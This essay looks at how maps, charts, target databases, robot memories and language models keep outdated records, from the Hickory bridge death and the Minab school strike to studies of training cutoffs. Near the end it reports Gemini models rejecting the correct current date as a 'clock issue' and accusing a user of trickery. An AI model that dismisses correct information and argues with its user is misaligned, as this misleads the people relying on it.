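Experiments suggest that people trust guidance more than they should. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead volunteers to a room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in, even though it had just guided half of them badly. The sample was small, and some volunteers may have guessed that the fire wasn't real.

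Following directions may also leave people less able to notice an error. Lin and colleagues cite a 2013 simulation study that found navigation aids can impair people's memory of their surroundings and their sense of direction. In the incidents Lin and colleagues collected, distraction was associated with more serious incidents and played a part in 21 of the fatal ones. In five of those 21, the driver was using a feature that wasn't needed for the route, such as zooming in on the map.

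General warnings to watch the road don't solve the problem, because people soon ignore them. A warning about a specific bridge might work better, but the map company has to know about the bridge first.

### The bridge at Hickory

Google did receive such a warning about a bridge in Hickory, North Carolina. Philip Paxson was driving home on the night of 30 September 2022 when, according to his family's lawsuit, Google Maps directed him over the bridge, which had collapsed in 2013. His car fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek, and he drowned.

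Living near a road doesn't help drivers much in catching an outdated map if they have never used that road. Paxson lived only about ten minutes away, but the lawsuit says he was generally unfamiliar with the neighbourhood.

No barrier blocked the bridge. The State Highway Patrol blamed vandalism for the missing barriers, according to Straight Arrow News' *Family sues Google over man's death after he followed Maps' directions*. This matters at night because headlights show up a barrier with reflectors but not a hole in the road. A driver at 35 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 40 m to stop. If the hole becomes recognisable only 30 m ahead, even an alert driver will go over the edge.

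Schoenbaum (2023) reports that another Hickory resident had noticed the error long before and used the "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to tell Google that it was sending drivers over the collapsed bridge. Google confirmed in November that it had received the suggestion and was reviewing it. According to the lawsuit, Google did nothing more. The company expressed sympathy for the family and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

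Hiru News, in a repost of an SFGATE article, says that Google Maps kept showing the bridge as usable until two days after the family sued. If so, the correction came three years after the resident's report. The earlier formula for how long a map stays wrong was based on the assumption that a company acts once it has enough reports. At Hickory, the delay apparently came from no one acting on the report, and more traffic or faster map releases wouldn't have shortened it.

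Some suggestions are mistakes or pranks, so a company has good reason not to accept them all. But it could provisionally close a road on its map while somebody checks. Suppose only one in 20 reports of a collapsed bridge is true, ten app users a day would drive each road, and a check takes a week. For every real collapse, the 19 false reports would cause 1,330 needless detours. At five minutes each, that is about 110 hours of extra driving.

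The benefit depends on how dangerous such an error is. Hickory had one known death in nine years, but the case became news because of that death, so it probably overstates the usual danger. If the true danger were a hundred times smaller, the policy would add about 11,000 hours of driving for each life saved, which is still reasonable. A warning that the bridge may be out would add less driving than a closure, though some drivers would ignore it.

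### Who pays for an uncorrected map

The Paxson family sued Google and the bridge's owners. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023) discusses whether Google owed drivers a duty of care, how much blame the owners bear, and the defence of contributory negligence. In North Carolina, that defence can defeat a claim if the injured person's own carelessness contributed even slightly to the accident.

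The legal question is then partly whether a careful driver would have caught the error. If a court thought so, it might award the family nothing, even if Google had ignored a clear report. Such a rule rests on the optimistic assumption that drivers will notice errors, as some developers also assume, and it weakens the map company's incentive to fix the map.

Holding a map company responsible for every outdated entry would go too far, because the company might drop quiet roads from the map or cover the screen with warnings. A narrower rule would make a company liable when it had received a specific report of a deadly hazard and failed to act within a reasonable time. Companies might then make reporting harder, so the rule would also have to cover those that provide no workable way to report a hazard.

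A case in India raises the same question of shared blame. In November 2024, three men in Uttar Pradesh died when their car fell from an incomplete bridge over the Ramganga river while they were reportedly using Google Maps. Floods had washed away part of the crossing, and police said there were no proper barriers or warning signs. They opened a case against engineers from the state's road department and an unnamed Google Maps official. The map was out of date if vehicles had used the crossing before the flood, but wrong from the start if the road had never properly opened. Either way, a barrier would have protected drivers whatever map they used.

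### Trained crews with several instruments

Sailors and pilots have more training than most drivers, and they have instruments to check a chart against. The minesweeper USS Guardian still ran aground at night on Tubbataha Reef in the Philippines in January 2013. Its digital chart had been wrong from the start, placing the reef about eight nautical miles from its true position.

The US agency that made the chart had learned of the error in 2011 and corrected it on one chart, but not on the more detailed one the crew was using. The Navy's investigation also blamed the crew, concluding that visual and electronic signs in the hours before the grounding should have made them stop and resolve the discrepancy. Instead, they kept following the chart. They relied too much on prior information, much like the networks that copied an old map when the cameras showed a different road.

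The crew of the Irish rescue helicopter R116 had far less time. In March 2017 it flew into Blackrock, an island off County Mayo, in the dark, and all four people on board died. Its terrain-warning system gave no warning of the island, which was missing from the system's database. This database too had been wrong from the start, since the island had always been there. According to Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit, a crew member saw the island on an infrared camera and told the pilots to turn right, but the helicopter struck it seconds later.

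A person did catch the error on R116, but too late to prevent the accident. A human check only helps if it leaves enough time to act, and darkness and speed both reduce that time. The better opportunity came in 2013, when a pilot pointed out that the island was missing from the database. As at Hickory, people knew about the error years before the accident, but the record in use had not been corrected.

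### Records of targets

Military planners often can't see the place they are about to strike, so they may only be able to check one record against another. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency. An officer had estimated its position from the street numbering on nearby roads and picked the wrong building.

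That position was wrong from the start. A check against a list of protected sites should have exposed the mistake, but the embassy had moved in 1996 and the databases still held its old address. One intelligence officer doubted the target and said so, but the strike went ahead. China rejected the American explanation.

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 involved an out-of-date record of the target itself. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the building once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, and that Iran fenced it off and turned it into a school over a decade ago. The monitoring group Airwars estimates that the strike killed 157 to 168 people, and has identified 123 of them as children.

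Human Rights Watch (2026), citing the New York Times, says that US officers created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting told the Washington Post (2026) that the first inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably because of an intelligence error. President Trump has disputed American responsibility, but Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that he later conceded that old intelligence may have played a part. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after the November elections. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from unnamed officials, but they agree that the data were out of date.

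Here, too, an analyst appears to have identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who developed targets didn't know, according to a US official who spoke to Associated Press. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon office responsible for updating the military's list of protected sites, said that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts to the office had stopped the work.

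The database also contained warnings. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, and that two sources gave "expediency" as the reason. These alerts concerned the age of particular records, unlike the blanket warnings that drivers ignore. But a commander can't tell from a record's age whether it is wrong, and most old records of military bases are probably still right. Under pressure to supply targets at the start of a war, commanders could easily come to treat the alerts as a formality.

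More reviewers wouldn't necessarily have helped. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with earlier ones. Reviewers who rely on the same outdated record will all make the same mistake, as cars with the same software would.

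A fresh look at the site would have been an independent check. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to compare new and old images of each target with an outdated record, and one in 500 of those targets contains a school or a hospital that the record doesn't show. The military would then need 500 hours, or about three months of one analyst's work, to find each such building. Several analysts could do that in days, and commanders could leave the unchecked targets until last. A system could enforce this check by blocking approval of any target with an expired record until somebody had examined a recent image. The alerts in the Pentagon's database apparently allowed commanders to go ahead without that check.

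## Out-of-date beliefs that experience does not correct

An old record doesn't need a scheduled check if acting on it takes the system to the place it describes. A car whose map wrongly shows a street as open will drive there and find the barrier. But if the map wrongly shows the street as closed, the car will take another route every day, and those trips won't show that the street has reopened. This error can last much longer than wrongly showing a street as open, though that mistake is more dangerous, as the collapsed bridge at Hickory showed.

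### Two mazes

Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tested both errors in 1990 with a simulated agent in a maze. The agent, Dyna-Q, gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and then starts again. It stores a value for each move from each square, which estimates the reward that will follow, and a model of where each move leads. After every real move, it simulates ten more with the model. Each real or simulated move adjusts a value:

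Q ← Q + β(r + γV − Q)

Q is the value of the move, r is the reward it brings, and V is the value of the best move from the next square. The learning rate β sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The agent normally makes the move with the highest value.

In one experiment, a short path led around the right end of a barrier. After 1,000 steps, Sutton blocked that path and opened a longer one around the left end. Over 50 runs, Dyna-Q took an average of about 800 steps to find the new path.

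The agent corrects its model of the blocked move the first time it bumps into the barrier. Most of the delay comes from the squares leading to the old gap, which still have high values. The agent keeps wandering near the old gap until these values fall far enough, and they fall slowly because each square's value depends on its neighbours'. Suppose these squares start at 0.8, γ is 0.95 and every best move now leads only to another square in the group. Even if β is 1, a full round of updates lowers the values by just 5%, so it takes about 14 rounds to halve them.

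The agent also has to discover that the left end is open, although its model may still show a wall there. It eventually tries the left end because the old path no longer brings any reward.

In the other experiment, the old path kept working. The agent first learned a long route around the left end, and after 3,000 steps Sutton opened a shortcut on the right. Dyna-Q did not find it during the test. Its model showed a wall where the shortcut now was, so simulating more moves only strengthened its preference for the long route.

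Occasional random moves would hardly help. Suppose the agent chose one of the four directions at random on one step in ten, and had to move away from its usual route five times in a row to reach the gap. The chance of each move would be 1 in 40, so the chance of all five would be about 1 in 100 million.

### A bonus for neglected moves

Sutton's solution, Dyna-Q+, makes a move more attractive the longer the agent has gone without trying it:

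Q ← Q + β(r + ε√n + γV − Q)

Here n is the number of steps since the agent last made that move in the real maze, and ε is a small constant that sets the size of the bonus. Simulated moves spread the bonus to neighbouring squares, so the bonus can draw the agent across the maze. Of the three agents Sutton tested, only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut.

The formula also gives a rough idea of when an agent will retry a wall. According to its model, moving into the wall leaves it on the same square, whose value is V, so the value of that move settles at ε√n + γV. This exceeds V, the value of the best alternative, when

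n > ((1 − γ)V / ε)²

If γ is 0.95, V is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, an agent standing next to the wall will retry it after 625 steps. Halving ε raises that to 2,500 steps. Because the square root grows without limit, the agent will eventually retry any wall it can reach, however strongly its model predicts that the wall is still there.

Most of these retries fail. Dyna-Q+ earned slightly less reward than Dyna-Q before the shortcut opened, and Sutton notes that it would eventually do worse in a maze that never changed. He suggests that a further learning process could adjust ε to suit how often the world changes. Even so, the experiment favors exploration, because the maze has only about 200 moves to check and bumping into a wall wastes only one step.

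### How a robot remembers a room

Household robots have a similar problem with objects. If a robot wrongly remembers a mug on the table, it will go there when someone asks for the mug, and it can discover the mistake. But if it has wrongly removed the mug from its memory, it has no particular reason to look at the table again.

*DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a memory works. The robot's camera records colour and distance, so the software can place each pixel at a point in the room. The software divides the room into small cubes and stores information about each occupied cube, including the time of the last observation, the image that observation came from and a list of numbers encoding what the object looks like. When somebody asks for a mug, the software finds the cube that best matches the word and checks the latest image of that cube for a mug.

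The system removes a cube from its memory when the camera sees past the cube's recorded position. Suppose the memory places a mug 1.2 m from the camera, but the camera now measures the nearest surface in that direction at 1.8 m. The mug can't be there, so the system removes its cubes. It keeps them if a box 0.9 m away blocks the view. It also keeps them if the mug's recorded position is more than 2 m away, because the distance readings are too noisy at that range.

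DynaMem, a robot memory, keeps moved objects at their old locations until new observations give it evidence to remove them, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). *MessyMem* (2026) describes another robot memory that keeps objects after they leave the camera's view. Keeping unseen objects is sensible because most things stay put while the robot is in another room, but it makes old and new entries look equally valid. DynaMem's exploration map can compensate by favouring the places the robot hasn't seen for the longest time.

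Liu and colleagues tested the system in three rooms, rearranging objects between requests to fetch and put down an item. It succeeded in 70% of 30 trials, compared with 30% for an earlier robot system with a fixed map. It failed to reach a moved object in 6.7% of trials, compared with 53.3% for the earlier system. In two New York apartments, it succeeded in nine of 17 trials. Only two of the eight failures occurred because it couldn't find the target or confused it with something else.

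Removing old cubes may explain little of this advantage. On recorded scenes, the system located objects correctly 70.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% when it added new cubes but never removed any. Adding fresh observations and searching when the object was missing probably helped more.

*Khronos* (2024) instead builds a map of how a scene has changed over time. It separates long-term changes from sensor noise, errors in the robot's estimate of its own position, and objects that move while the robot is watching. A robot could use this history to work out where the mug was yesterday as well as where it is now.

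### Moving the target again and again

A longer test shows why a robot should act on evidence that a record is wrong. *HSGNav* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores furniture as a stable map and treats each small object's location as a revisable hypothesis linked to a piece of furniture. When the robot reaches the recorded place, it takes new pictures, and a vision-language model judges whether the target is there. If it isn't, the system stops using that record in future searches.

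The researchers ran 51 sequences in simulated homes. In each one, they moved the target to different furniture three times, then asked the robot for it once more without moving it. The table shows how often the robot found it.

| Search | Refuted records withdrawn | Refuted records kept |
|---|---|---|
| After the first move | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| After the second move | 80.4% | 70.6% |
| After the third move | 78.4% | 60.8% |
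| Repeat search, target not moved | 76.5% | 52.9% |

Both versions checked each place before declaring success, so the growing gap comes from the robot repeatedly following old records to the wrong furniture. When the robot kept those records, 23.2% of its travel in the repeat search was towards places it had already found empty, compared with 3.2% when it withdrew them. The robot had only one attempt in that search, instead of three, so each bad record did more harm.

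On a separate set of 42 tasks with moved objects, checking mattered more than withdrawing refuted records. The full system succeeded on 57.1% of the tasks, compared with 50.0% when it kept refuted records and 28.6% when it did no checking. The difference between 57.1% and 50.0% is only three tasks.

### When "not there" is the mistake

Withdrawing records works well when the robot can recognise an empty table. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026) found that a real robot often can't. They used Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, with a vision-language model checking its camera images. The model never reported a target in the 193 images without one, but it missed a visible blue chair in 10 of 15 images. By Bayes' rule, such a miss should lower the odds that the chair is there by only about a third. The model detected an orange traffic cone in all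 16 images that showed it, so missing the cone would be much stronger evidence that it isn't there.

Looking again from the same place added little information. Spot left and returned to each of eight viewpoints six times, and consecutive visits gave the same result 36 times out of 40. The model missed the blue chair on every visit to all three of its viewpoints, and it gave the same answers after the researchers took the chair away, so no rule that only counts misses could distinguish a chair that was there from one that was gone. A rule that dropped a memory after one to three misses kept only three of the eight valid memories. A rule that waited for six misses kept five, but still dropped all three memories of the chair.

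This complicates a method in *Lifelong small-object navigation in changing object layouts*, where Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have a robot return to the camera position from which it recorded an object. The new image is then easy to compare with the old one, and a difference is more likely to reflect a real change than a new angle. But if the robot misses the object, it should look from somewhere else before it draws a conclusion. Even this isn't always enough, because when Shrote and colleagues counted only misses from clearly different positions or angles, the rule still rejected valid memories of the chair.

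They therefore propose demoting a memory instead of deleting it. After failing once to find an object, the robot stops using the remembered place as a destination but keeps the record, and a later sighting restores it. They tested this after removing a red stool. From three starting points, a version that forgot its earlier failure chose the stool's old location every time, while the new version always chose to search elsewhere. They didn't measure whether this made the search faster.

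Demoting a memory only partly solves the problem of the closed street. If the chair is still there, the robot now avoids the place where it could find the chair, and has to come across it on another errand. The experiments didn't test how often a demoted memory recovers. Liao and colleagues' results are encouraging, since new observations restored 93.3% of the records their system had wrongly withdrawn, but their robot presumably kept passing the same furniture while looking for other things. A robot that rarely enters a room would get fewer chances to correct its records, as would a car fleet that rarely uses a road.

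### Old places that become right again

Old locations are also worth keeping because people return to old routines. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated households in which a resident falls ill, recovers and falls ill again. During the illness, a drinking glass is more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand than in the kitchen. Nobody tells the robot about the illness, and it can search up to three rooms for each object.

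Under one simple rule, the robot lists every room where it has seen an object and searches them in order, starting with the room where it saw the object most recently. Over ten households, this rule chose the right room first 82.1% of the time, compared with 77.0% for a language model that revised written notes each night. Part of the rule's lead came from updating the list after every room. When the list could be updated only at night, the rule did no better than the notes.

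The stored sightings mattered most when the illness returned. For objects that changed rooms, the rule's accuracy fell by 59 percentage points on the first day of the first illness, but by only 31 on the first day of the second. When the researchers deleted the sightings from the first illness, the second fall was as large as the first. With the written notes, accuracy fell by 51 points the first time and 48 the second. The notes included the glass's move to the bedroom but not the resident's illness. This part of the study covered only three households, so the exact sizes of these falls are uncertain.

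These results are compatible with the case for withdrawing refuted records. The simple rule moves an old room down the list when the robot sees the object somewhere else, so the robot still tries the newest location first. If the glass isn't there, the old room is a better guess than a room where nobody has ever left it.

### Spending effort on rechecking

A robot can also go and look before anybody asks. In *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* (Bogenberger, Harrison and colleagues, 2025), a robot's trust in an object falls while the object is unseen, and the robot uses that trust to decide where to look next, much as Dyna-Q+ uses its bonus for neglected moves. Trust never falls low enough for the robot to delete an object only because it hasn't seen it.

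Researchers rearranged two offices joined by a hallway and gave a real robot ten minutes to find the changes. It found 87.5% of the added objects and all of the removed ones. A robot that drove to random places found 37.5% and 40%, and one that patrolled on a fixed grid found 25% and none. The percentages suggest only about eight additions and five removals. In a single office all three methods did well, so deciding where to look matters mainly when the robot can't see everything in the time available.

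Ghosh (2026), in *Memory for Attention*, works out how to divide a limited number of looks. Suppose that object i changes at rate λᵢ, that a wrong record of it has a cost of wᵢ, and that the robot checks it fᵢ times per unit of time. If changes between checks are rare, the record is wrong for a share of the time close to λᵢ/(2fᵢ). Minimising the total cost for a fixed number of checks gives

fᵢ ∝ √(wᵢλᵢ)

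Keys that move 16 times as often as an equally important chair should therefore get four times as many looks. The increase is less than 16-fold because the keys will soon move again, so each look stays useful for less time.

In simulations with 951 objects, a far simpler method worked nearly as well as learning each object's change rate. The robot multiplied the age of each record by the object's importance and checked the objects with the highest results. When importance varied widely, learning the change rates made the records at most 3.8% less stale than the simpler method did. When all objects were equally important, the simpler method usually did better. A developer who doesn't know the change rates can therefore still get most of the benefit.

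### Is exploration too dangerous?

Critics can reasonably object that checking for changes is riskier for a car than for an agent in a maze. Driving into a closed lane to find out whether it has reopened could kill a worker. A robot that keeps checking on mugs around a home uses up its battery and annoys people.

The cost can be part of the decision. Suppose a robot avoids a hallway because boxes once blocked it. A check costs c, the chance that somebody has cleared the hallway rises by λ per day, and each day of needless detours costs b. If the robot checks every T days, its average daily cost is c/T for checking plus about λbT/2 for detours after the hallway has reopened. The sum is smallest when

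T = √(2c / (λb))

If a check takes two minutes, the detours add one minute a day and λ is 1%, the robot should check every 20 days. If 100 robots share the result and each would save a minute a day, one of them should check every two days. Raising ε in Dyna-Q+ has the same effect as shortening T, but the agent applies one ε to every move, while a robot or car can set a separate T for each place.

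In traffic, c is very large if the only way to check is to drive into the closed lane, and a car should effectively never do that. But a car can use its cameras to look down a closed street as it passes the end, whereas the maze agent has to make a move to learn its result. The map company can also ask the road authority or send a survey car with a human driver. It could give each closure an expiry date that triggers such a check, but the date shouldn't reopen the street on the map, since roadworks often overrun.

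A company that suspends all driverless freeway service faces the same problem on a larger scale, because its cars no longer encounter the closures that would show whether new software works. The company needs another source of experience, such as test drives with a person at the wheel.

In homes, it may often be better for a robot to risk meeting an obstacle than to plan around it. Ghosh also tried planning a robot's routes around places where objects were likely to move. This was expected to reduce disruptions by about 35%, but when objects moved during the simulation, the robot had to change its route only about 4% less often and travelled 14% further. A slow robot that finds a chair in its way can usually stop and go round it, so avoiding every path that might be blocked would take more effort than it saves.

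## Whether a language model can allow for its own training cutoff

A home robot can go back to the table and look again, but a language model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, even if many of its users have found that a bridge is closed.

Suppose a driver in December 2026 asks an assistant for the quickest way to a town across a river. The assistant's training data end in June 2025, and the bridge on the route it usually recommends collapsed in February 2026. The assistant may well be able to work out that its data are 18 months old, but it can't work out from this which bridge is gone. If one bridge in 5,000 collapses or closes for good each year, any given bridge has a 99.97% chance of still being open after 18 months. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant would therefore recommend the collapsed bridge with great confidence if it relied on memory alone.

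Knowing how old its information is helps the assistant only if it then checks for changes. By the threshold rule, if sending a driver to a missing bridge is a million times as bad as a needless two-second search, the assistant should search whenever the chance of a closure is above one in a million. Here the chance is 300 in a million, so the assistant should search. But it first has to recognize that the age of its information matters to a question that mentions neither dates nor bridges.

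### When the knowledge really ends

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, but the effective cutoff, after which a model knows little about a subject, can be years earlier. Cheng and colleagues showed this in *Dated Data* (2024) by testing which month's version of the same Wikipedia pages a model predicted best. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues reproduce some of the results in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). RedPajama-7B's training data ran to June 2023, but the model best predicted the June 2019 versions of the pages.

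*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's knowledge can be older than its official cutoff, which are outdated material in web crawls and failures to remove duplicates. A crawl from 2023 contains many copies of older pages. If a bridge stood for 60 years and fell a month before the crawl, thousands of pages may describe it as open and only a handful report the collapse. An assistant could therefore recommend a route over a bridge that fell before the assistant's official cutoff.

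Cheng and colleagues' method needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies often keep private. Pęzik and colleagues instead asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have predicted. They had another model grade the answers from 0 to 2, then used a change-point method to find the dates when the scores dropped.

| Model | Cutoff given by the developer | Measured drops | Cutoff given by the model |
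|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | November 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | – |

A model's answer about its own training cutoff is unreliable. An answer that is too early does little harm if the model also has today's date, because the model will treat its knowledge as older than it is. But a model that assumes hardly any time has passed since training will have no reason to check whether the bridge has changed.

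Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023, while the share of questions it declined rose from 28.7% to 46.8%. If declined questions scored zero, it averaged about 1.75 on the questions it answered both before and after that date, so its overall average apparently fell because it declined more often. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32.2% of questions after its measured cutoff and averaged about 0.28 on the rest, so it would be more likely than Claude Sonnet 4 to make up an answer about a recent event.

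A question about the news suggests that dates matter, but other questions depend on the date less obviously. Pęzik and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 indirectly whether a factory worker with a certain level of lead in the blood needed medical attention. The level equalled a limit that the European Union had set in February 2024, but the model relied on less protective American thresholds and gave no sign that its knowledge might be out of date. Requests for directions also depend on the date without making it obvious.

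### What year a model assumes

Training also leaves a model with an assumption about the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this assumption through grammar and with a direct question.

In the grammar test, the model continues a phrase such as "In 1960 there". If 1960 is in the past, the next word should be "was" or "were". The researchers repeated this for many years and took the model's implicit year to be the earliest one for which

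P(is, are or will) > P(was or were)

Across 13 models that had not yet been fine-tuned as assistants, the implicit year was on average within ten months of the end of the training data. The Wikipedia method was off by 2.7 years, but not all of that gap is error, because the method measures which version of the facts a model learned best.

Researchers directly asked a one-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo2 for the current year, using ten different wordings. Before fine-tuning, its answers averaged 2011 and varied widely. After fine-tuning, it consistently answered 2023. When the researchers shifted every year in the fine-tuning examples by a fixed amount, the answer shifted with them. A model therefore learns which year to give late in training, from a fairly small set of examples.

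The researchers then tried to change both years with a prompt that gave the current year, using each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The one-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on prompts of this kind, stated the year in the prompt in 94.6% of trials, but its implicit year matched the prompt in only six trials (1.7%). The implicit year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched at most 12 of the 351 values.

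| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Implicit year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion parameters | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

Fine-tuning the smallest model didn't reliably move both its stated year and its implicit year either. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose eight target years between 1988 and 2223 and fine-tuned a copy of the model for each, using examples with shifted dates. The stated year always came within a year of the target. The implicit year came that close only for 2029 and 2041, and with a target of 2223 it stayed at 2022.

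The researchers also edited the model's weights. An edit aimed at the stated year moved it to all eight target years but left the implicit year between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at the choice of tense brought the implicit year within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. The two answers seem to depend on different parts of the network's computation. In a larger OLMo2 model, the researchers could change the tense by altering a small part of the internal state at the year itself, but they found no consistent source for the stated year.

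### From grammar to directions

The grammar test doesn't measure whether the assistant checks the bridge, which is what matters to the driver. A model could write "In 2026 there will be" out of habit and still follow an instruction to look up road closures. A model that states the correct year may not use it when it plans a route.

Most of the tested years are also irrelevant to a deployed assistant, which has to allow for a gap of perhaps one to three years. The nearest future year in the detailed prompt results is 2029, and the implicit year did move to 2029 in that case. One success is weak evidence, but the 1.7% mostly measures how the model handles years like 1900 and 2200. The models are also small, and the largest Qwen3.5 did far better than the rest.

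Another of the paper's tests is more like the bridge example. The researchers asked about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. Before fine-tuning, two OLMo2 models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of prompts, and an older answer that had once been correct for 81%. The same kind of model can therefore have a nearly correct implicit year and still give facts from years earlier.

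In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a prompt telling them to act as if their knowledge ended earlier than it did. In one test, they chose 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 could date correctly, set the pretended cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years before it, and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model correctly said no in 72% of cases. When it had to restate the cutoff and recall a relevant fact with its date before answering, the figure rose to 89.5%.

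Longer reasoning could make things worse. On questions where a later event affected the answer only indirectly, GPT-4o succeeded 50.5% of the time with the plain instruction, 66.4% when it restated the cutoff and recalled a dated fact, and 25.1% when told to think step by step. An assistant might therefore do better if it wrote down today's date and the date its training ended before planning a route. But Llama only had to set aside an event it knew about, whereas the assistant has to allow for a collapse it never learned about.

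### Detecting answers that have changed

When searches are slow or expensive, an assistant has to choose which answers to check. A model can recall an outdated fact as confidently as a current one, so relying on low confidence can miss answers that need checking. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for a better signal inside six models with up to nine billion parameters.

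They collected 1,342 facts about who led governments, coached teams, chaired organisations or owned companies. A fact counted as changed if the answer in April 2026 differed from the answer at the model's cutoff. They then trained a simple classifier on h, the list of numbers inside the network as it begins its answer:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers measured how often a changed fact scored higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 50%. The classifier averaged 87%, while methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged 49% to 56%.

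No model can contain a record of events after its training, so the classifier presumably detects facts that were likely to change. Elbadry and colleagues compared it with a formula that doesn't use the model at all:

s = 1 − exp(−ρΔt)

ρ is how often the answer changed each year before the cutoff, and Δt is the time since then. This is one minus the survival curve used earlier for stop signs. For facts that had changed before, the formula scored 71%, well above the confidence methods, and the classifier scored 91%.

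For facts with no earlier change, the formula dropped to 50% and the classifier to 78%. A bridge that has stood for 60 years belongs to this group because its recorded rate of collapse is zero. The classifier was also weaker on facts that rarely appear with dates in a large collection of training text, which may include facts about a small rural bridge.

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the classifier's scores reflect each model's own knowledge. When an answer changed between two models' cutoffs, the older model got the higher score on the same question at least 97.5% of the time. But each model's classifier was trained on labels based on that model's cutoff, which could explain part of the difference.

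In a simulation that checked a fifth of all answers, the classifier caught 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for a common measure of uncertainty. Checking selectively would usefully reduce the number of searches for questions about football coaches, but it would protect drivers poorly, because more than a third of the outdated answers would go unchecked and a search takes so little effort.

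### Search results can be outdated too

A search may return a ten-year-old travel page that recommends the drive across the bridge. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured the effect of such pages with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019 that come with supporting passages. They selected the questions whose answers can change, looked up the facts as of July 2025, and calculated

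gap = share of answers matching current facts − share matching the 2019 answers

For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, adding the old passage changed the gap from +2.7 points to −12.2, a shift of about 15 points towards the old answers. Arguably, the prompt implied that the model should answer from the passage, because the passage appeared next to the question without a date.

Larger models seem harder to mislead in this way. In *MINED*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed models a picture, such as a photograph of a footballer, and asked a question with a date in it, such as which club the player belonged to on that day. They then added text describing an earlier situation.

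| Model | Gave the text's outdated answer | Gave that answer without the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 77.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. In *MINED*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85% on questions that named a specific date but only 34% on questions about what was "currently" true. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because some current answers are newer than the model's training data. Drivers who ask for directions almost always want current ones, even though they don't say so.

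None of these studies tests roads, bridges or buildings as a separate category. *MINED* covers countries, sport, companies, universities, organisations and competitions, and most of the other questions concern office-holders, prizes and news. The results may not carry over to places, because anyone who asks who the mayor is knows that mayors change, whereas bridges don't change on a regular schedule and a request for a route may not mention the bridges along it.

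A direct test would use bridges and roads that closed on known dates before and after a model's cutoff. Researchers would ask for routes, not facts about the bridges, and vary whether the assistant could search and whether the results included an old page. They would also include some bridges that had reopened, so an assistant couldn't get a perfect score by avoiding every bridge.

### Models that reject the date

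A correct, up-to-date source doesn't help if the assistant treats it as a mistake. In April 2025, a user posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum. The model had found dates in 2025 and attributed them to "a system clock issue". The clock was right, but the model rejected the dates because they conflicted with its training data.

Gemini 3 had similar trouble that November. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when told the year, and accepted the year only after it got access to live information. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) says other users described similar arguments with language models. A post by the programmer Simon Willison, which van Adrichem and colleagues cite, describes a Google image model that placed December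 2024 in the future even though its documented cutoff was June 2025.

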